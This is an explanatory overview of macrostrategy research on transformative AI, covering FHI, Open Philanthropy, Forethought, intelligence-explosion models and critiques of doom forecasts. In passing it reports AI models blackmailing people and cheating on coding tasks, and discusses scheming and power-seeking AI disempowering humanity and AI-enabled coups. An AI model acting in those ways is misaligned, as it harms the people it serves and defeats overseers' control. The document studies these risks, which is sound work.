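# Macrostrategy research on transformative AI, as a field and as a career

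## What macrostrategy research is and how it began

Macrostrategy research is the study of how present-day actions may affect whether humanity survives in the long term and, if it does, what sort of lives people (and perhaps other minds) lead. A research group at Oxford University developed it from 2005 onwards. Most people who do it today study the possible arrival of AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as farming or industry did.

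Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Oxford group, describes macrostrategy as research into the ways that humanity's long-term outcomes "may be connected to present-day actions". His colleague Anders Sandberg speaks of investigating "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future. Both descriptions appear side by side in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Bostrom's is very broad and, read literally, includes a good deal of climate policy and constitutional law. Sandberg's is more specific about what a researcher should look for.

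### Crucial considerations

A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that, if taken into account, would overturn a plan's direction rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explained the difference with a hiker crossing a forest with a map and compass. The hiker keeps correcting the heading and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load without running out. Then the hiker discovers that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. The corrections to the heading were based on a meaningless reading, and making them more carefully wouldn't have helped.

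Bostrom defines a crucial consideration more precisely for people who share a fixed standard of value, as utilitarians do. For them, it is a consideration that radically changes the expected value (the value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) of some high-level subgoal. People adopt subgoals, such as "speed up technology", because they can't directly calculate the good of all future history. Bostrom keeps the looser wording for wider use because a crucial consideration could overturn utilitarianism itself.

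Bostrom's own 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" contains a real example. If total welfare is what counts, there seems to be a strong reason to expand into space as fast as possible, because delay wastes the resources of the reachable universe. But a catastrophe could end humanity before the expansion began, and that loss would be far greater than the loss from delay. The same moral premise therefore favours caution over speed.

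Such reversals can accumulate, and Bostrom calls a series of them about one goal a deliberation ladder. He suspects they are more common in macrostrategy than in private life. Billions of people have tried to stay healthy and raise families and have learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering the far future.

### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

"Transformative AI", the field's usual term for the technology it worries about, comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote that AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a transition,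 or if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. AI-based surveillance or weapons would probably qualify too if they became the main cause of a change that large.

This definition is based on a system's effects, so a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a stricter term, meaning a machine that can match people at any intellectual task. "Superintelligence" means a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain.

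An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The modern version of the argument relies more on growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the fact that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They argue that once the AI total begins to rival the human one, research will speed up sharply, and a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

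The distinctive difficulty, according to the paper, is that people and institutions would not speed up to match. The paper illustrates this by imagining the last century at ten times its real pace. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

### Neighbouring fields, and the lack of a name

Sample questions from neighbouring fields show roughly where macrostrategy stops. A researcher in technical alignment might ask how to build an AI that obeys its written specification at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is inclined to think this is harder than writing a specification that forbids catastrophe. In AI governance, the key question in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is what decision-makers can do to shape the AI transformation as it unfolds. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began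 inside Bostrom's group. Global priorities researchers ask how to do the most good with limited resources. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that relied chiefly on philosophy and economics, built its agenda around that question.

A typical macrostrategy question is which of the problems caused by AI people can leave for aligned superintelligent AI to solve later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* devotes a whole section to it. Some problems can plausibly wait, but an agreement to share power after AGI may be feasible only if people work on it before the intelligence explosion starts. If so, solving alignment wouldn't solve every problem, and some governance work has a deadline that the people doing it may not have noticed. Answering the question isn't itself alignment or governance work, but the answer affects what people in those fields should do.

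Even so, macrostrategy has no sharp boundary with related fields. The *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), places it close to the "foundational" end of global priorities research. According to the entry, macrostrategists assess very general hypotheses and invent concepts, while people comparing causes usually work on more concrete questions.

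The field also has no agreed name. *Macrostrategy research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the label but acknowledges that no single term has become standard and that many places doing the work won't use this one. Their staff may call it "AI strategy" or "strategic readiness" instead. Searching for "macrostrategy" therefore misses much of the field, and any count of its researchers depends heavily on who is included.

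### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin. Its members wanted to find neglected topics that deserved attention, show that progress on them was possible, and hand them on to others as they matured. In 2006 Bostrom called the agenda "opportunistic", meaning that the institute would pick questions that were open to analysis and where new insight would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. The work rested on an assumption, which Sandberg states openly, that people can investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and learn things that bear on decisions. How far that was true became a long-running research question at FHI.

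The method involved dropping topics as well as finding them. FHI's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and the subject took up much of the staff's time for some years. By 2010 its likely impact looked minor compared with that of global catastrophic risks and AI, so the institute moved its focus elsewhere, though Sandberg and some others continued related work.

AI became a main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a research project with its own study group, and in 2014 into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was writing the book.

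A second shift came when FHI's researchers concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting companies and governments to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up a governance programme. It became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to become GovAI. This is one of the clearest examples of the hand-on model in the institute's history, though the team also left to escape university bureaucracy. Sandberg writes that for many of FHI's topics, outside associates did most of the work of building the field.

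The word "macrostrategy" emerged only in the Future of Humanity Institute's later years. The page of its Macrostrategy Research Group listed AGI alongside population ethics, game theory and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations in so large a universe). The field has since narrowed to concentrate on AI. 80,000 Hours' advisers think it is becoming hard to do serious macrostrategy without giving AI some attention.

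Just before the pandemic, FHI had grown to about 40 staff, and Open Philanthropy had become its most important funder. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Researchers drifted away, the Faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he warns that his history is not unbiased, and it gives only one side of this dispute.

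### Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations

The second strand of the field began at a funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2016, Karnofsky argued that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but admitted that he could not hope to be very convincing because his view rested on many undocumented conversations. Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority based on beliefs that outsiders could hardly check.

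Open Philanthropy started building its worldview investigations team in 2019 to fix that. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the team would pick out debatable views that drove the choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and set them out so that outsiders could criticise them. Carlsmith, who joined in 2019 and later led the team, recalls the hypotheses being summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In other words, transformative AI may arrive within decades, the change may come quickly once it starts, its effects may be enormous, and they may be disastrous.

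The team imagined a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers. They wanted that reader to be able to follow the reasoning and either be persuaded or point to where it went wrong. Their model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its cost-effectiveness analyses of programmes such as anti-malarial bednet distribution. Carlsmith and his colleagues knew that most readers would never go through the arguments in such depth, but hoped that some would spot-check them. They thought that even the possibility of being checked would improve their own thinking.

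The work was slow, and Karnofsky reported after the first year that it had been much harder than expected, though he had expected it to be hard. The questions drew on several fields without matching the methods of any of them, so researchers had to learn several large literatures without expecting to become experts in them. The team had started on a range of questions about AI risk but narrowed its focus to one, whether there was a strong case that transformative AI might well arrive within a couple of decades. It added one researcher, Tom Davidson, to work on this question that year, and later published long reports.

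The worldview team wound down in the second half of 2025. The former leader of a separate team, which had helped set priorities among global catastrophic risks, explained in a forum reply why both teams had ended. Management closed the priorities team because it wasn't on track to answer the leadership's most important strategic questions. The worldview team ended because its members left for other jobs, including Carlsmith, who went to the AI company Anthropic. Little dedicated research capacity remained on the catastrophic-risk side, though the former leader added that grantmaking there involves a good deal of research. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, keeping its mission and setting out to advise many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

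### Forethought, and the field in late 2026

Forethought, the organisation that most plainly continues both strands, was founded in mid-2024 by Davidson, MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. It launched publicly in March 2025, on the same day as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On its *Careers* page, Forethought compares the style and focus of its work to those of FHI and the worldview team, and on its *Donate* page the staff write that those two groups inspired them. Forethought has a reason to claim respected predecessors when raising money, but Davidson's move from the worldview team to Forethought is a concrete link to Open Philanthropy.

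The name Forethought causes confusion because two organisations have used it. MacAskill founded the first, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry, it worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute and ran fellowships for academics. The new Forethought took over the foundation's legal and administrative structure and wound down its programmes. It studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI, including threats such as AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

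Forethought is a nonprofit company in Oxford, separate from the university and funded by private donations. In November 2026 its *About us* page listed 14 staff, nine of them in research posts. Its recent work, like FHI's, covers exotic topics. In the autumn of 2026 it posted a piece revisiting how fast a software-driven intelligence explosion might go, and another on using superintelligent surveillance aboard space probes to prevent "galactic anarchy".

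Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company registered in August 2023, some months before FHI closed. His press page, *Media resources and contact information*, lists him as founder and Director of Research and mentions his recent work on the ethics of digital minds, but it does not describe a separate programme for the organisation. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025.

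80,000 Hours considers Forethought the clearest example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Elsewhere researchers often combine such questions with other duties, in universities, at grantmakers, or on the "preparedness" teams of some AI companies. The main other homes in its guide are these:

| Organisation | Relevant work |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and forecasts of AI development, including *AI 2027* |
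| ACS Research | Neglected risks such as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI step by step |
| Redwood Research | Mostly technical work on controlling and aligning AI, with some on overall strategy |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | A "strategic readiness" agenda |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Research and grants on concentration of power and on avoiding worst-case futures |
| Longview Philanthropy | Grantmaking research on how to make the future better |
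| Coefficient Giving | The Short Timelines Special Projects team |
| Future of Life Institute | A Futures Team |
| Foresight Institute | An Existential Hope team |
| Rethink Priorities | A new AI strategy team and a Worldview Investigations Team |

Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Claire Zabel* describes the Short Timelines team's job as finding and carrying out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. This work is closer to execution than the work of Open Philanthropy's former worldview team ever was. The Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, shares only a name with that former team and works mostly on topics other than AI.

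## How a macrostrategy question is worked through

Macrostrategy has no standard method, but a project tends to go through roughly these steps:

1. Pick a question whose answer could change somebody's decision. It's easy to pick one because it is fascinating, when every possible answer would leave funders and governments doing the same thing. Timing matters too, since later AI systems may do the work anyway. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an EA Forum discussion, includes an estimate that a 90% chance of this makes a topic about ten times less valuable to work on now. Topics differ so much in value that a discounted one can still be the best choice.
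2. List the considerations on both sides. The temptation is to stop as soon as the list supports a conclusion. Bostrom also keeps track of ideas that settle nothing alone but might matter once another piece turns up.
3. Find the consideration on which the answer turns, by asking which one would reverse the conclusion if it were false. Counting reasons is a poor substitute, because one strong reason can outweigh ten weak ones.
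4. Model that consideration, in equations if possible and otherwise in a careful argument. The researcher has to choose what to leave out. Some people then trust the result more than the inputs deserve, and others refuse to give any number, which makes it hard for a critic to say what is wrong.
5. Seek hostile review while the draft is still cheap to change. Reviewers who share the author's premises will miss the errors in them. Forethought's staff comment on each other's drafts every week, but one new research fellow, replying to Lizka Vaintrob's post *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)* (2025), worried that the group was "a bit of an echo chamber".
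6. Publish, with the weak points easy to find. Perfectionism can hold a paper back for little gain, and Vaintrob admits to bouts of it, which colleagues with the same habit reinforced.
7. Hand the result to people who can act on it. Publication alone often won't do this, particularly when, as 80,000 Hours points out, the topic is abstract and suggests no immediate policy. Forethought hired Stefan Torges to take its findings to AI companies and develop policy ideas from them, though a colleague conceded in 2025 that this might not work.

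The third step is especially treacherous, because a further consideration can always turn up and change the answer.

### The nanotechnology ladder

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom worked through the example of whether responsible people should fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He borrowed part of the example from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

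The obvious first answer is yes, because the technology could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. But it could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, so the answer becomes no. If the technology is possible, though, somebody will almost certainly build it. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, so responsible people should fund it. But in Bostrom's example, the responsible people are already ahead. More money would only get them there sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers, so they shouldn't add any.

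The fifth consideration, from Drexler, is less obvious. Hardly anyone is preparing for the dangers, and hardly anyone will until a massive development project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts with less knowledge and takes longer to finish. To get the most preparation time, people should therefore start the project immediately and push it as hard as they can.

The order in which the technologies arrive also affects the risk. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, whereas nanotechnology would do little about the danger from superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that humanity will eventually develop all of these technologies unless civilisation collapses. If he is right, people can only choose the order in which they face the dangers. They should then want superintelligence first and oppose funding for nanotechnology.

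The seventh consideration is that a small group opposing the funding probably won't change a national budget, but it will annoy nanotechnology researchers and look anti-science to everyone else. It would do better to befriend the researchers and press for safeguards.

By this point the advice has changed direction six times, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think it has stopped. But the question has changed too. The first six considerations bear on whether more funding would be good, while the seventh bears on whether a small group should campaign against it. Someone could accept the seventh and still wish for less funding. Several of the others rest on factual claims that a researcher could check, such as who is ahead and when serious preparation usually begins. Part of the remedy is therefore to state exactly who is deciding what, and to check the facts before adding more considerations.

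### Why the advice keeps reversing, and how to act anyway

Bostrom suggests several reasons, besides the lack of experience and feedback, why utilitarians who care about the far future keep meeting these reversals. One is that evolution may have fitted ordinary preferences to opportunities people can exploit, but it has not done so for preferences about galactic civilisations.

Another reason is that the goal itself is hard to understand. If the universe might be infinite, for example, utilitarians struggle to compare infinite amounts of good or to explain how anyone's actions could change the total. Or humanity may be close enough to a pivotal moment, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to see roughly what will shape the future but not what to do about it. Lastly, thinkers may only recently have found some of the key tools for exploring such questions, and may still be making basic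 discoveries with them.

If the reversals happen because the tools are new, they should become rarer as people finish using those tools. But if the cause is a lack of feedback, more thinking may just produce more reversals.

Bostrom says he has no crisp answer to what people should do in the meantime, but he offers some suggestions. He advises against hasty action, especially if it can't be undone. But waiting can also be risky. In the nanotechnology case, holding back could let irresponsible developers win permanently. He also recommends investing in more analysis, which is his own line of work. Finally, he suggests that someone who has seen several seemingly decisive arguments fail should change their estimates less than the next one seems to warrant.

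To handle uncertainty about morality itself, he recommends imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true. The delegates bargain, and the person does what they agree on. This stops a favoured theory from deciding everything, and the resulting recommendation is unlikely to be totally crazy.

People can also give more weight to near-term aims while their reasoning about the far future remains unstable, and they can build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. Here Bostrom cares less about gaining new powers than about the tendency to use powers well. He accepts that a later crucial consideration could overturn this advice too, but thinks it is a reasonable guess.

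### Signposts

A chess program can't calculate every game to its end, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position with rough measures, such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Bostrom wants similar measures for humanity's prospects and calls them signposts.

For a quantity to be a good signpost, people must be able to tell whether a given action raises or lowers it, and they must have strong reason to believe that more of it is better, or worse. "Expected value" fails the first test, because knowing that more is better doesn't show which actions increase it. The number of people in a lecture room fails the second, because it's easy to count them but hard to say whether the world needs more.

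Progress in computer hardware does better on both counts. Bostrom's best guess in 2014 was that slower progress would be better. Faster computers would probably bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They might also let people build it by brute force, with little understanding of what they were doing. He didn't think the argument was conclusive. If nanotechnology were about to wipe everyone out, for instance, gambling on early AI might be wise. He also set aside, for the moment, whether anyone could slow hardware progress.

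He was fairly comfortable wanting more international cooperation and faster work on controlling AI, but he found it very hard to judge whether economic growth should be faster or slower. His most striking example was a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list and makes the place run slightly better. The main long-run effect might be to hasten AI a little, which would make the world worse in expectation. He meant the example to show how hard these judgements are, but it also shows that they give little guidance for everyday decisions.

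### Would automated AI research cause an explosion?

A signpost gives the direction of a change, but some decisions also depend on how large or fast the change would be, and for those a researcher needs a model. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks whether better software alone could make progress go faster and faster if AI took over all of AI research while the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed. The answer could change policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, which would soon become a poor guide to what the leading systems could do if software alone sped up progress in this way.

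Better AI makes for more effective AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but researchers find the easier improvements first, which slows it down. Eth and Davidson express the balance between these effects as r, the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research ever done in the field. Software "doubles" when an improvement helps further research as much as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware would.

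The rest is short. If one doubling of research gives r doublings of software, one doubling of software needs 1/r doublings of research, which multiplies the cumulative total by 2^(1/r). Each software doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce doing that research is now twice as productive, so the time required is only half of that:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

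When r is exactly 1, the multiplier is 1 and software grows at a steady exponential rate. From a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 14.3 months | 17.0 months |
| 1 | 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 | 63% | 7.6 months | 4.8 months |

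A small difference in r compounds over time. After five years, r = 0.8 gives almost four doublings, about a 14-fold improvement, while r = 1.2 gives almost seven, more than a 100-fold improvement.

The starting pace also matters. Twelve months makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but Eth and Davidson use one month in their illustration because a vast AI workforce would speed up research from the start. At that pace, even r = 0.7, which they call a "fizzle", yields roughly a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year before progress slows substantially.

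To estimate r, Eth and Davidson relied mostly on the research group Epoch, which had compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch's median for image recognition was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem, but Eth and Davidson consider those fields less relevant to the leading AI systems.

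The next adjustments to r are judgement calls. Eth and Davidson estimate that improvements made after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might plausibly double it again, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 0.8 and 1.2, so the measurements alone can't show whether progress would explode or fizzle out. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, but they were reluctant to give a figure at all in case readers anchored on it.

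The people they thanked for comments on a draft included Karnofsky, MacAskill and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the Epoch analysis. These readers were well informed but hardly hostile. Some of the most useful criticism came later, in print.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is computing power for experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if useful experiments must grow with the largest models, millions of extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to run them.

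Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, research labour can readily replace computing power. In the other, which accounts for the growing demands of the largest experiments, labour can hardly replace it, so more labour without more hardware may not be enough for an explosion. They say that limited data constrained both estimates.

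Training time looks less likely to prevent a software intelligence explosion. Training a leading system takes months, but Eth and Davidson point out that the runs could get shorter. If the first took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of them would fit within 20 months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Physical limits must also push r below 1 eventually, though nobody knows how far away they are. The follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also accounts for the distance to those limits, the initial speed-up, and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel.

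Parallel work matters because the simple formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They average estimates from three fields, which imply an r of about 1.4, and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, compared with 82% under the simple formula for the same r. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, provided r held steady and nothing else slowed progress.

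A deeper objection is that using a single r assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r into efficiency returns, which measure how fast AI gets cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do, and capability returns, which measure how fast the tasks that only humans can do stop holding research back. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

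The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn randomly from plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the experimental bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu.

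The exercise is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between human staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Better records could move estimates of r either way, since existing ones are too high if past software gains depended on ever-growing computing power and too low if they miss large gains made after the main training.

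Chan and colleagues' paper is also an attempt at the last step, handing the work over. Its authors included Eth, Davidson and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and it urges policymakers to consider making such reports compulsory. Eth and Davidson had suggested in 2025 that companies disclose measurements of software progress to trusted outsiders. Eighteen months later the idea had much better-placed advocates, though it was still only a recommendation.

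### Solving problems or understanding the situation

People at Forethought disagree about how soon to reduce a confusing situation to a tractable problem. Vaintrob thinks the group too often tries to "look for solvable problems and solve them", when it would often do better to admit confusion and try to understand what is happening. Vaintrob complains that proposals can rest on ideas that don't fit together. For example, plans to strike deals with AI systems that might be scheming against people seem to assume a lot about what sort of entity people would be dealing with. Even ordinary terms such as "alignment" or "an AI" may carry unexamined assumptions.

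Several colleagues agreed with most of the post, so the dispute is about emphasis. One shared the worry that an intense focus on impact can kill curiosity, but reported that others at Forethought wanted more of that focus. They thought that most work on AI futures is poor and won't matter, and that a researcher can easily spend the day on interesting but pointless questions. The new research fellow who feared an echo chamber missed the quick feedback from reality that empirical research had provided, and sometimes felt that the team was just writing documents with no clear prospect of achieving anything.

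The work on r gives some support to both sides. Eth and Davidson turned an unwieldy question into a number that other people could estimate, which gave critics something definite to correct. But Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, still find it unclear how a measure of software progress should weigh efficiency against capability. Vaintrob would like the group to spend more time on this sort of confusion.

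## How to judge whether the work is right or useful

The field's critics share the worry of the Forethought fellow who missed quick feedback from reality, but they put it more harshly, calling such work unfalsifiable. Their objection is that a theory about AI systems nobody has built may make no predictions that anyone can check before having to make a decision based on it. The theory could still be true, but if it were false, the people relying on it wouldn't find out in time.

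### Who makes the charge, and against what

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rather than the whole field. The book argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences, and that a superintelligent one would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the argument.

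Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and say Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't have one. They don't demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as very little evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The book's online appendix lists real misbehaviour, such as models that blackmail people or cheat on coding tasks, but the critics think these failings look human rather than alien.

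That last reply is hard to reconcile with the title. If the evidence favours "human drives" over "alien drives", then the theory does predict something, and the dispute is about what it predicts. A reader defending the book argued that the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument doesn't need a demonstration. This is fair, but the argument's premises still need support, and some of them concern how training shapes existing AI systems.

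Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader version of the charge. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They concluded that people can judge how plausible such futures are, but can't prove or disprove them. Some of the papers define dangerous AI by its sentience, which is hard to observe from outside. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI avoids this problem because it is based on effects. But the review covers only work in two academic databases, so it leaves out the books, blogs and institute reports in which most macrostrategy appears.

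The closest thing to a criticism of macrostrategy itself is a comment by a reader called Serhat on Forethought's funding appeal, *Research on how to navigate the transition*. Serhat noted that the measured range for r, the key number in the software model, is too wide to determine whether progress would explode. Serhat also wanted evidence that AI-enabled coups are likely relative to other threats, and asked what findings would convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong.

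### What could count against each kind of work

How to judge the work depends on what the researcher is claiming. A dated forecast is the easiest claim to test, but a single outcome rarely shows whether the forecast was good. If someone gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and it doesn't arrive, the forecast may still have been good. It is more useful to check many forecasts, or a set of intermediate predictions that come due early.

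A conditional model predicts what will happen if some condition holds. The model of a software intelligence explosion, for example, assumes that AI takes over AI research. Nobody can observe the result until that happens, but people can measure the inputs, run the model on past data, and see whether another reasonable equation gives a different answer. Serhat's point about r is a reason to be less confident in the model's output, but not a reason against building the model.

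No observation can refute a purely moral or conceptual argument like the one about astronomical waste. Critics can still challenge it by finding an invalid step or by showing that its premises imply something its defenders can't accept. Being unfalsifiable is no more damaging to such an argument than to the rest of philosophy. Drawing practical advice from it, however, also requires factual premises. Bostrom's preference for caution over speed assumes that caution lowers the risk of catastrophe, which is partly an empirical question.

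### Biological anchors

Enough time has passed to test some of the forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of badly estimating both when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. His main evidence was two reports by its staff.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with nature to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when someone could afford it. The median requirement was about 10^28 calculations if training resembles the learning in one human lifetime, and about 10^41 if it resembles all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Cotra weighted these and four intermediate possibilities, added assumptions about better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets, and got a median date of about 2050.

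That now looks far too late. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is near the early end. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was less than two and a half years away. His forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress.

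Other parts of the report were much more accurate. It correctly predicted that more computation would keep producing more capable AI, and it forecast billion-dollar training runs by 2025. One participant in the Yudkowsky discussion compared the cost forecast with a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050.

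People disagree about what went wrong. One participant blamed the omission of AI's own contribution to AI research, which Davidson later added in a separate report. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes the error to the estimate of the computation needed, which was the hard part. Kokotajlo had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people start with a date and then look for numbers that produce it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, the framework allowed a wide range of dates, and the result depended mostly on the inputs.

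### Carlsmith's six premises

The other report was Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021. He split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
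| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

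The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky argues that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting the path to it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. He calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People avoid probabilities near 100%, forget that the fourth step may be almost certain once the first three have happened, and overlook other paths to the same outcome.

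Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities formally addresses part of this objection, but it doesn't show that he adjusted them enough. The total is fragile, since raising the two 40% figures to 60% brings it to nearly 12%. Rapid AI progress tests the estimate less than one might expect, because making the first premise certain raises the total only to 8%. A reader can see from the table that the main disagreement is about the third and fifth premises, which is a good reason to write an argument this way.

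### Did the estimates steer the money?

Yudkowsky's larger accusation was about funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the chance of ruin had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and said that merely tolerating dissent wouldn't count.

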